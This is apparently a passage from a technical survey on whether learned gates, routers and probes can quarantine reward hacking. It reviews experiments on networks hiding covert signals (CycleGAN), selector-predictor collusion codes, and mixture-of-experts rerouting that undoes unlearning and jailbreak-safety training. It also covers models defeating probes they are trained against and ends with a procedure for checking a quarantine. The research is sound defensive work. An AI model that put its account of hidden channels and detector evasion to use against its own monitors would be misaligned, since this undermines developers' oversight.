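The loss is low when converting a photograph $x$ to a map and back closely reproduces $x$, and converting a map $y$ to a photograph and back closely reproduces $y$. It is meant to make the generated map show the same streets and buildings as the photograph. But an ordinary map does not contain enough information to rebuild the photograph, because it omits details like roof colors and individual trees.

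The network still reconstructed details that seemed to be missing from the map. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain gray area on the map, and the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. $F$ had learned to encode the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and $G$ had learned to decode it. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction, while smooth noise had little effect.

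Chu and colleagues could also make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map. The signal needed became weaker during training. They took this as a sign that $G$ was cooperating, because it was becoming more sensitive to the patterns $F$ produced.

An opposing network, the discriminator, judged every map, but the hidden pattern left the maps realistic enough to pass. An adversary that checks one property doesn't necessarily block a hidden signal carried by another. The JPEG result suggests a simple countermeasure, which is to disturb the features that could carry a signal and see whether performance collapses. For the coding policy, that could mean stripping comments and renaming variables before the gate reads a program, so that the comment that served as a password in the opening section would no longer reach the gate.

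### Closing the channel

Later work has tried to remove the channel altogether. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) shows that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the selected features.

Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum. Predicting the label perfectly should require both features, but the selector can give the label away through its choice of what to reveal. Suppose it reveals only the first feature when both are 1, only the second when exactly one is 1, and neither when both are 0. The predictor can then get the label right every time, although it sees only three of the eight feature values across the four cases.

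Oosterhuis and colleagues found no earlier method that met the condition. Their method meets it by revealing features in steps, where each decision is irreversible and based only on the features already revealed. A quarantine gate could hardly work this way, because it has to react to the material it keeps out.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) takes another approach that keeps the joint training. Its example is a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales above it. Temperature always matters, because it determines which sales count. But many systems replace an unselected value with zero, so the selector and predictor can learn to blank out the temperature on every warm day and treat the zero as meaning "warm", which leaves temperature out of the explanation on those days. Jethani and colleagues had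 measured this kind of omission in synthetic data, where jointly trained methods selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases and REAL-X selected it every time.

Hide&Seek fills each gap with a random value drawn independently from that feature's own distribution, so the gap no longer looks blank. A strict guarantee against leakage would require values that fit the selected features, which are hard to generate. A predictor could in principle notice unlikely combinations of values, but Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

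The problem remains open in text classification. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still describes a selector and predictor trained on one shared loss as the standard framework. Larger pretrained networks have made the selections worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders on beer reviews using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The standard design scored 41.8 with a small recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT, a pretrained language model.

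They also found that in 47.7% of test reviews, the BERT version predicted correctly even though its selection contained at most a fifth of the annotated words and was at least 30% filler, such as punctuation and prepositions. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to BERT blending context into every word, which makes the words harder for the selector to distinguish. Their method prunes irrelevant words first and uses the full text to constrain the predictor. It improved F1 by up to 17 points over earlier methods with pretrained models.

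Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, search for the code directly. They add a network, the attacker, that selects words from a review to make the predictor answer wrongly. If the predictor has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can select a period from a negative review and flip the prediction. The predictor then trains to give an undecided answer on the attacker's selections. On hotel reviews about service, this raised the selections' F1 from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy went from 97.5% to 97.0%. The high accuracy before this training did not indicate good selections.

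Liu and colleagues say that earlier remedies for degeneration, including the complement predictor, can still fail. They also trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a full-text classifier given the same fragments reached about 58%. The high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, and the fragments could not carry a message because they were selected at random. The test therefore mainly shows how readily a predictor fits meaningless patterns, which is the step that lets a code between selector and predictor start.

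### A poor selector that stays in place

Joint training can also get stuck on bad selections without any code. The four researchers behind the complement predictor later described a failure they call interlocking. The predictor trains only on what the selector picks, so it becomes good at using those words and stays bad at using others. Switching to better words would at first increase the loss, so the selector sticks with its choice. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, illustrate it with two sentences, A and B, of which A is more informative. Written as losses, their numbers are:

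| | Predictor fitted to A | Predictor fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

If both networks have settled on B, the loss is 2. Changing only the selector raises it to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. Shifting the selector gradually also raises the loss before lowering it. Suppose the selector picks A with probability $p$, and the predictor is whichever of the two gives the lower loss at that $p$. The loss is the smaller of $20-19p$ and $2+8p$. It starts at 2 when $p=0$, climbs to about 7.3 at $p=2/3$, and then falls to 1 at $p=1$.

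Yu and colleagues proved that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities. With the best predictor at each point, the loss is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is always concave and can have a separate local minimum at each corner.

To provoke interlocking, researchers pretrained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, then trained both networks together to judge aroma. The first sentence usually describes appearance and contained the right evidence in 0.5% of test reviews. After 10 epochs of this pretraining, the networks mostly recovered, reaching an F1 of 61.5. After 20 epochs, the selector still picked the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews, and F1 was 11.0. Accuracy fell much less, from 82.6% to 76.8%.

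The proposed remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's probabilities. This predictor guides the selector, and another loss keeps the two predictors' answers close. In the 20-epoch aroma test, A2R raised F1 from 11.0 to 46.3. It failed in the hardest test, on palate, where the selector still chose the first sentence 97% of the time. On ordinary data with no forced bad start, A2R raised F1 for palate from 51.0 to 58.0 and accuracy barely changed, so milder interlocking seems to occur naturally.

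The earlier mathematical model predicted a similar trap for a quarantine whose gate learns from the task reward, in which early chance differences can determine which module handles a task. Yu and colleagues show that ten extra epochs of a bad start can be enough to decide the outcome in a trained system.

### From a selector to a quarantine gate

The codes required no intent to deceive, only a loss that both networks could lower together and a spare channel, which one network could vary, the other could read, and the loss did not otherwise constrain. A gate trained on the task reward shares that reward with the policy, and programs have many spare channels, such as comments, variable names and the order of functions. The gate sends the signal to the predictor in a rationale model, whereas the policy sends it to the gate in the password example. CycleGAN is closer to the password example,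 because the network that produces the content also hides the signal.

The incentive to collude could be stronger in a quarantine. A rationale model usually predicts correctly even when its selections are meaningless, so a code between selector and predictor only lets it select a few words fewer or avoid a difficult stretch of training. In a quarantine, a tampered program that gets past the gate can earn the full reward for a problem that the policy could not solve.

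However, a quarantine's code may be harder to find than a selector's. The reviews and images come from fixed, labeled datasets. The selector has to sample its choices, but any choice is scored immediately, and a code can be as simple as a position. A coding policy first has to discover tampering, then happen to produce it together with some harmless mark, and the gate has to let a few of those programs through. These experiments don't show how long that would take in reinforcement learning, or whether it would happen at all.

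These experiments also leave out labels for the gate, which a quarantine's designers would try first. The selector in the basic design gets no labels showing which words are right, so nothing competes with the task loss. The earlier calculation suggests that enough correct labels would outweigh the reward on the kinds of hack the labels cover, but none of these studies had misbehavior labels to test this.

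## Router experiments: what routers learn from the task objective

No published experiment seems to have directly tested a reward-trained quarantine, which would mean training a language model by reinforcement learning, training the gate on the same task reward, and checking whether the gate still separated cheating from honest work. Searches of preprints from June 2025 onward found none. The closest studies each omit part of this test. Ward and colleagues quarantine reward hacks in language models, but a monitor decides the routing and the reward does not train it. In the grid world of Cloud and colleagues, the reward partly trains the gate, but the policy only moves between squares. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train a router and a language-model policy on the same reward, and Sun trains a router with a much smaller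 policy, but neither includes misbehavior for the router to isolate.

### A router inside the policy's objective

Sun's moon lander runs in LunarLander-v2. The agent receives small rewards and penalties during the descent, and the result of the landing comes at the end. It learns with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy.

The router blends four advantage estimates that differ in their discount factor $\gamma$, which Sun set to 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. A reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth of its value at 0.5 and 99% at 0.999. The estimates can also differ greatly in size. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, the value of a state is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times $R_{\max}$ for the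 four factors.

The slope given earlier, $w_j(\hat A_j - \hat A_w)$, moves weight toward estimates that are above the current blend. Suppose the four weights are equal and the spacecraft makes a bad move, for which the estimates are −1, −2, −3 and −10, from the most short-sighted to the most long-sighted. The blend is −4, and the four slopes are +0.75, +0.5, +0.25 and −1.5. The update moves weight away from the −10 estimate, which reflects the most damage, and so raises the blended advantage without improving the flying. Sun rescales the blended advantage within each batch, as PPO usually does, but this does not put the four estimates on a common scale before the router blends them.

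To measure this, Sun defines the HackRate as the share of steps at which the estimate with the most weight is also the largest one:

$$\text{HackRate} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\arg\max_i w_i = \arg\max_i \hat A_i)\big]$$

In five runs with different random seeds, the HackRate rose early in training to well above one quarter, the score of a router that chooses at random. Soon afterward, the entropy of the router's weights collapsed toward zero, which means the router was putting almost all its weight on one of the four estimates. Equal weights would give the maximum entropy, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The returns stayed unstable and poor.

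The pattern fits the formula, but it comes from one environment, and Sun gives no statistical comparison between this agent and one without a router. The runs are therefore better evidence of what the router did with its weights than of how much this hurt the landing. The collapse resembles the earlier theoretical case of a gate that ends up treating hacks and honest work alike.

Sun also tried a router without gradient training. It gives more weight to estimates with smaller prediction errors $\delta_i$, in proportion to $e^{-|\delta_i|/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. With errors of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and $\tau=0.5$, for example, the first estimate gets 61% of the weight. The near future is easier to predict than the distant future, so the estimate with the shortest horizon often got the most weight, and returns were again poor. Removing the reward's gradient fixed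 one fault but exposed another, because a small prediction error does not make an estimate relevant to landing. A quarantine that relied on whichever of several detectors had the lowest error could have a similar problem if that detector covered only the easy cases.

The remedy was to remove the router from the policy's objective. The policy learned only from the estimate with $\gamma=0.999$, while another part of the network kept predicting the short-term values as an extra task. Sun compared this agent with one that used the long-term estimate without the extra predictions. With the extra predictions, the worst of the five runs was better and results varied less between runs, but the difference in average return had a p-value of 0.316, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 32% of the time if the two agents were equally good. Neither agent had a router, so this comparison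 doesn't measure how much removing the router helped. Sun had also expected the extra predictions to make the long-term advantage less noisy, but the data did not support this.

### Training with routing on and using the model with it off

*Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, the image-generation study mentioned earlier, trains a generator with the same kind of mismatch between training and use as a quarantined model. The generator builds a picture in steps, and normally every patch can draw on every other patch. During training, the method restricts some patches at three of the ten steps. Each restricted patch can draw only on itself and one other patch, and the two together make up a quarter of the picture.

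The method produces two pictures from the same prompt and starting noise, with different random restrictions on the generator each time. A reward model scores both. The update moves the unrestricted generator's predictions toward the steps that produced the better picture and away from those that produced the worse one. After training, the generator runs without the restrictions.

In the main run, the skill carried over to the unrestricted generator, whose reward on 64 fixed prompts rose from 3.94 to 10.20 by step 40 and was 9.91 when training ended at step 50. The fading described earlier, in which only the restricted pictures' reward kept rising, occurred in other runs, for which the paper gives no figures. Keeping the restricted steps closer to the unrestricted ones reduced the gap.

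The method chooses restrictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the existing attention between patches, and no gradient trains this choice. The fading therefore did not require a router that learns to exploit the reward. A difference between the configuration that earns the reward and the one in use may be enough to cause it.

A quarantine could be more exposed to this problem because ordinary quarantine training never computes the output of the kept part alone, while the image method at least adjusts the unrestricted generator's own predictions. The image researchers noticed the fading because they tested the unrestricted generator during training. Developers of a quarantine could do the same by regularly testing a copy of the model, with the removable part switched off, on tasks that it cannot hack.

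### Routers that keep choosing the same experts

Many large language models use routers to save computation. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. The router and the experts normally train on the same loss.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reports that such a router tends to keep choosing the same few experts, through the self-reinforcing loop that the earlier model predicted for a gate blending two modules. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) attributes the start of the loop to some experts performing better in the first iterations.

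The 2017 paper countered this with an extra loss on uneven use. The loss adds up the weight each expert receives over a batch and penalizes the squared ratio of the standard deviation of these totals to their mean. If four experts receive totals of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the squared ratio is 1.08, and if each receives 25, it is zero. Later designs balance the load in other ways, but *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still calls collapse a common challenge.

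This remedy suits experts that are meant to share the work, but not a quarantine. If 5% of attempts are hacks, a loss that rewards equal use of two modules would push half of all attempts into the one that the developers will delete. They could set the target at 5% instead, but any 5% of attempts would satisfy the loss, whether or not they were hacks.

Yang and colleagues show what a current router can learn from reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model has four experts, each a small set of weights added to the same frozen network. Before each action, the router picks one expert based on the goal, the current observation and the recent history. The backward pass treats this discrete choice as a smooth blend, so the router receives a gradient from the training signal.

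The full system completed 93.8% of tasks, compared with 88.3% for a version with a single set of added weights. Without the loss that balances the experts, the router sent nearly all decisions to one expert and the completion rate fell to 87.5%, no better than the version with a single set of added weights. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of two to three points.

The experts also specialized without labels. One handled 73% of exploration steps and another 82% of object-manipulation steps. On 50 episodes that people had divided into phases, the router's assignments matched those phases on 87% of steps. So a reward-trained router can separate kinds of behavior if the separation helps with the task. Tampering with tests and solving problems might differ enough for a router to separate them too.

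Even so, the split would be too imprecise for a quarantine. About 18% of the manipulation steps went to other experts, and if hacks spread in the same way, the kept modules would learn from some of them. Nothing in the reward determines which expert learns which behavior. A quarantine may also have only two modules. With two experts, Yang and colleagues' router had less than 60% confidence in 31% of its decisions, compared with 12% for four experts. They attribute this to the router having to merge incompatible phases. In a coding model with two modules, the most useful split might be between two honest skills.

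The router also made ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 100 failed attempts, the researchers attributed 23% to rapid switching between experts and 18% to choosing the wrong expert. In one case, a small change in the observation triggered a switch, and the agent left the sink before the mug was clean. The agent loses its reward when it makes these mistakes, so training works against them, whereas in misrouting as defined earlier, the wrong choice earns more reward than the right one.

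### Routing around knowledge instead of removing it

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge and keep the rest. Experiments on mixture-of-experts models show that training can reach a low loss either by changing the experts that hold the knowledge or by routing the relevant text to other experts. Rerouting satisfies the objective but defeats its purpose, because the original experts keep the knowledge. These studies use supervised losses rather than task reward, but the router and the experts still share an objective.

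In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this shift. They tested four standard unlearning methods on two models, using text and questions about hazardous topics. As one method ran, the experts the model chose for the hazardous text overlapped less and less with those the original model chose, while the unlearning loss kept improving.

In one test, only the routers could change, so every expert's weights stayed the same. One model's accuracy on four-option questions about the hazardous material fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, which is about chance. But its general-knowledge accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8%. Changing the routers had disrupted the whole model, so the low score on hazardous questions was not evidence of selective forgetting.

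In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest that training favors this shortcut because a single small matrix, the router, controls access to all the experts in a layer. They also measured larger gradients on the routers than on the experts. Their main model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. To measure how much the routing changed, they divided the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning by the total number selected at either time. On text whose knowledge the model was supposed to keep, the averages for four unlearning methods ranged from 0.45, equivalent to about three of the eight experts changing, to 0.21, equivalent to about five.

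They then tested whether the new routing had left hazardous knowledge in the model. For hazardous questions whose experts had changed, they ran the unlearned model with the original model's choice of experts. Accuracy rose from 26% to 37%, where chance is 25%. An attacker would not need access to the router, because putting five example questions before each test question raised accuracy to 38%. In an ordinary model without separate experts, the same prompts raised accuracy only from 25% to 27%.

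Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found something similar in safety training. They fine-tuned all the weights of a model to refuse harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. They then ran the trained model on each jailbreak with the original model's routing. The table shows how often another language model judged the answers harmless, and how much of the improvement disappeared under the original routing.

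| Type of jailbreak | Before training | After training | After training, with original routing | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 73% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 51% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 59% |

At least half of the improvement depended on the new routing, although the experts had changed too. The experts most associated with successful jailbreaks were active only 15% to 18% less often than before.

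Liang and colleagues' own method trains those experts with the router frozen, then trains the router with the experts frozen. Restoring the original routing lowered this version's score by only four to six percentage points. That comparison somewhat favors the method, because its routing had stayed closer to the original, so the test changed less. In a second test without this weakness, the researchers copied only the repaired experts into the original model. Harmless answers rose from 10% to 74%, so much of the repair was in the experts themselves.

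A quarantine inside a mixture-of-experts policy could fail in the same way. Suppose a penalty trains the router to avoid an expert that can tamper with tests. The policy stops tampering, but the expert remains in the model, and a new kind of prompt or further training could bring it back into use. Deleting the quarantined experts also changes the routing, since attempts that used them must go to other experts, possibly ones the router had learned to avoid. Developers could check for this failure by running the final model with routing recorded earlier in training, as both research groups did.

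### Why freezing the router is not enough

Zhuang and colleagues found that the choice of experts shifted even when the router was frozen. A router's decision also depends on the activations that reach it, which change when training updates the layers below. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, freezing the router raised the routing measure only from 0.43 to 0.57, so about two of the eight experts still changed instead of about three. General-knowledge accuracy was 32% with the frozen router and 35% with a trainable one.

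A gate that reads the policy's activations could drift in the same way, even with a stop-gradient. Parekh and Goyal's probe avoids this by reading a frozen copy of the original model instead.

Zhu and colleagues instead let the router train but restrict its updates. On text that the model should remember, an update may not change the scores of the experts already in use or raise another expert's score enough to displace one of them. They enforce this only approximately, on small batches. The routing measure rose to 0.96 and general-knowledge accuracy to 65%. Forcing the model to use its original experts raised accuracy on hazardous questions only from 24% to 27%. Training took 1.71 times as long.

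The restriction worked best when training could change all the experts. In that case, forcing the original routing recovered three points, compared with seven when training could change only the most relevant expert. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that changing one expert is not enough when several hold the knowledge.

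A quarantine could use a similar restriction to preserve the gate's decisions on a set of correctly labeled attempts while the policy trains. The gate could still adapt to other attempts, so the restriction would not protect its decisions on a hack unlike any in the set.

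## Probe experiments: checking a co-trained detector with a fresh one

A detector trained alongside a model can stop firing because the model has lost the property the detector was trained to detect, or because the model has changed in a way that defeats only that detector. The detector's score can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers freeze the model, train a new detector on it, and check whether the new detector finds the property that the old one no longer detects.

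A toy example shows how misleading the co-trained detector's score can be. Suppose an encoder stores a yes-or-no property as a single number, +1 or −1, and keeps flipping the sign as the detector learns it. The detector may be right only half the time on average, as if the number carried no information. Freezing the encoder stops the flipping, and a fresh detector can then be right every time.

### An adversary at chance, a fresh classifier above it

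Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. A small recurrent network, the encoder, turned each tweet into a vector. One classifier used the vector for a harmless task, predicting either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary used the same vector to guess the author's race, gender or age. The adversary minimized its own loss $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the encoder minimized $L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{adv}}$, so the encoder's loss went down when the adversary guessed badly.

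The race data had 166,000 training tweets, with dialect used as a proxy for race. The gender and age data had 160,000, from a collection covering 436 users. Both sets were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary's final accuracy was within four points of 50% in every setting. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets.

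| Task and hidden trait | Fresh classifier, encoder trained without adversary | Fresh classifier, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some information, mostly about race, but its own score greatly overstated the amount. Fresh classifiers trained and tested on the adversary's training tweets still reached 58% to 64%. This is evidence against the possibility that the encoder and adversary had memorized those tweets and removed the information only from them.

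Strengthening the adversary helped in some cases but not others. For race and sentiment, none of the five larger adversaries beat the original one. An ensemble of five adversaries lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but an ensemble of two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten, the model could not learn the main task. Giving the adversary more weight helped with gender and age, until training became unstable. Periodically restarting the adversary from new random weights did not help.

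*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) later reported the same pattern. An adversary's signal faded during training, but a simple classifier fitted afterward recovered a considerable amount of the information that was supposed to have been removed.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) raised a serious objection to the original result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the fresh classifiers on other data. On tweets by people who did not appear in the training set, accuracy was about 53.5% for both traits, still better than chance. On other collections of tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts, it was mostly indistinguishable from chance. The same was true of classifiers fitted to the encoder trained without an adversary. Barrett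 and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned correlations specific to one sample. They did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 unseen tweets from the same corpus.

A fresh detector for a quarantine could make the same mistake. If the policy tampers mainly on twenty particular problems, a detector that only recognizes those problems will score well on new attempts at them and fail on other problems.

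### Toxicity probes in a language model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) asked whether training a language model against probes makes it unreadable to other probes. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, reply to toxic online comments. Each probe was a linear classifier applied to the average activation at one layer and trained on labels from a separate program that rates text for toxicity.

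Their first method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For each comment, the original model generated five replies, and they used the probe to select the least toxic as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. For comparison, they also made the selection with the text-rating program instead. Their second method was supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, which normally makes a model more toxic. They added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss and backpropagated through the frozen probe.

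They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Probes retrained afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text rater | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
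| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO with probes preserved detectability better than DPO with the text rater, though one might fear the opposite. Fine-tuning with probes showed no such advantage. The probes used in training became slightly worse, and retrained probes did about as well as if training had used no probe.

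Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected answers. The model may also have had little opportunity to search for replies that would fool the probe, because the original model wrote all the replies before training began and the probe never scored new ones from the model being trained. The results are also noisy. Each condition was run only once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so adding a probe to fine-tuning resulted in just three fewer toxic replies.

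AUC can also hide a practical failure, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two toxic replies score 2 and 1, two harmless ones score −1 and −2, and the alarm goes off above 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the AUC is still perfect but the alarm never goes off. Wehner and Fritz think that something like this happened in their fine-tuning runs, and that resetting the threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

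### Retraining the probe during the run

Wehner and Fritz never fed their retrained probes back into training, so their experiment cannot show whether doing so helps. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this. Its main harmfulness experiments used two language models that readily answered harmful requests. One loss pushed the activations behind their answers toward the side a probe classified as harmless, and another limited how far the models drifted on ordinary requests. The researchers either froze the probe or refitted it after each of the 50 training steps.

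When the probe was frozen, its loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary, much as in the threshold example. Refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees to follow the shift, and harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, refitted probes raised a model's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

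The safer behavior was often odd. The two models almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled, especially those from one of the models. The honesty experiment did not have this problem.

Fresh linear probes still worked after training. For Llama 3 8B, one of the harmfulness models, they had an AUC of 0.89 before training and 0.90 after training against a single linear probe. The AUC after training was 0.90 whether the training probe had been frozen or refitted, although only refitting had made the model much less harmful. So a fresh probe's AUC was almost no help in telling which model had improved.

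This is evidence for refitting probes rather than freezing them, at least over short runs. Nanda feared that repeated refitting would make activations unreadable. That did not happen in 50 steps, though some later layers became harder to read when the researchers trained a new probe from scratch each time. The setting was also easier than a quarantine's, because the researchers always refitted the probes on the same labeled texts, which the model could not influence. A quarantine's detector may have to learn from whatever the policy writes.

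### Recoverable information and used information

A successful fresh detector shows that the information can be recovered, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it was useless for this task. Fresh probes still recovered tense from the models' representations with about 80% accuracy, nearly the same as when the training data had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training.

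Recoverability and behavior can even change independently. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained sentiment classifiers on tweets in which dialect and sentiment were correlated. They measured how well a fresh classifier recovered dialect and how much the true positive rate (the share of positive cases classified correctly) differed between the two dialect groups.

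| Method | Fresh classifier's accuracy | Gap between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 85.6% | 31.8 |
| Deleting directions that predict dialect | 66.6% | 25.1 |
| One adversary | 84.3% | 13.0 |
| Several adversaries with different random starts | 85.3% | 12.0 |
| Several adversaries trained to differ | 84.5% | 8.4 |

The method that hid dialect best left a large behavioral gap, while the adversaries cut the gap by more than half but barely reduced how well a fresh classifier could recover dialect. Part of the encoder was fixed, which limited how much the adversaries could remove. Han and colleagues also found that different random starts did not make the adversaries diverse enough, because they tended to learn similar representations. Developers who keep several detectors in reserve could face the same problem if the detectors differ only in their random seeds.

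A detector with high accuracy may not have found the right property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved for a simplified linear setting that a probe can rely on features that are merely correlated with its target, even when the target's own features would suffice. They also proved that an adversary can be as accurate on a representation that still contains the target as on one that doesn't. If 80% of tampered programs are for hard problems and 80% of honest ones are for easy problems, a detector that uses only problem difficulty is right 80% of the time. Comparing tampered and honest attempts at the same problem would remove that shortcut.

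Amnesic probing instead deletes the information and checks whether the model's behavior changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. But Kumar and colleagues found that deletion could ruin classifiers that had never used the information, because it also removed features those classifiers needed. They recommend testing behavior on cases where the usual correlation does not hold. If a classifier known not to use the information gets 90% of those cases right and the one under test gets 72%, their score for reliance on the information is $|1 - 72/90| = 0.2$.

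When a fresh detector finds nothing, the result is also hard to interpret, since a stronger detector might find something. Trying detectors of several sizes gives some indication of whether it would. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), an image study, classifiers with one to four layers, trained on between a quarter and all of the data, recovered gender with 68.5% to 71.0% accuracy. A plateau like that makes a large undiscovered signal less likely, but no finite set of detectors can rule one out.

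### Checking a quarantine

For a coding policy trained with a learned gate, these results suggest the following procedure.

1. Before training, set aside detectors of different designs, and keep their verdicts away from the reward, the gate and the choice between runs. Run them throughout, and watch their scores as well as their AUC.
2. Freeze the policy and collect attempts at new problems. Label them with sealed unit tests and human review, never with the gate's own decisions.
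3. Train fresh detectors of several sizes on these labels. Put all attempts at a given problem on the same side of the split between training and test data, and include tampered and honest attempts at the same problems.
4. Count how often the policy actually tampers on problems where tampering pays and honest work is hard, with the quarantined part switched on and then off.

The last step tests whether the misbehavior is gone from the deployment configuration, and the third tests whether anyone could detect what remains. If the gate doesn't fire while the policy still tampers, but a fresh detector works, this suggests that the policy has evaded the gate and that developers can replace it. If the fresh detectors fail too, developers can rely only on the behavioral tests.

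Sample size limits both steps. With 200 balanced test attempts, the accuracy of a detector that guesses has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 56% accuracy would be weak evidence that a detector does better than chance. With 10,000, as in Elazar and Goldberg's development set, the standard error is half a point. A policy that rarely tampers may not produce enough examples to train a fresh detector. Developers could then have the frozen policy read tampered programs from earlier in the run, but this tests whether its activations register tampering in a text it is given, and they may differ when it tampers itself. If 500 behavioral tests find no tampering, the true rate on such problems could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

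## Reinforcement learning experiments: judges updated along with the policy

In the probe experiments, the researchers chose the texts on which they refitted their detectors, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy writes those texts. The closest counterpart to a quarantine's detector in reinforcement learning is the judge, a model that scores the policy's answers to produce the reward. Several groups have kept training the judge, or an opponent that argues in front of it, during the run. None of them trained the judge on the task reward, so these experiments test detectors with a better training signal than a reward-trained gate would have.

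### Human labels, early and late

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the real score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward predictor learned to give the preferred clips a higher total reward. It estimates the probability that a person prefers the first clip in a pair as $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the total rewards it gives the first and second clips. The agent trained on the predicted reward while people kept judging its newest clips.

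To test whether continued judging mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that collected every comparison at the start. The agent soon reached situations that those comparisons did not cover, an early example of the auto-induced shift described above, and the predictor captured only part of the real reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, producing extremely long rallies. The comparisons in this test came from a program with access to the real score, so the failure came from collecting them too early rather than from human error.

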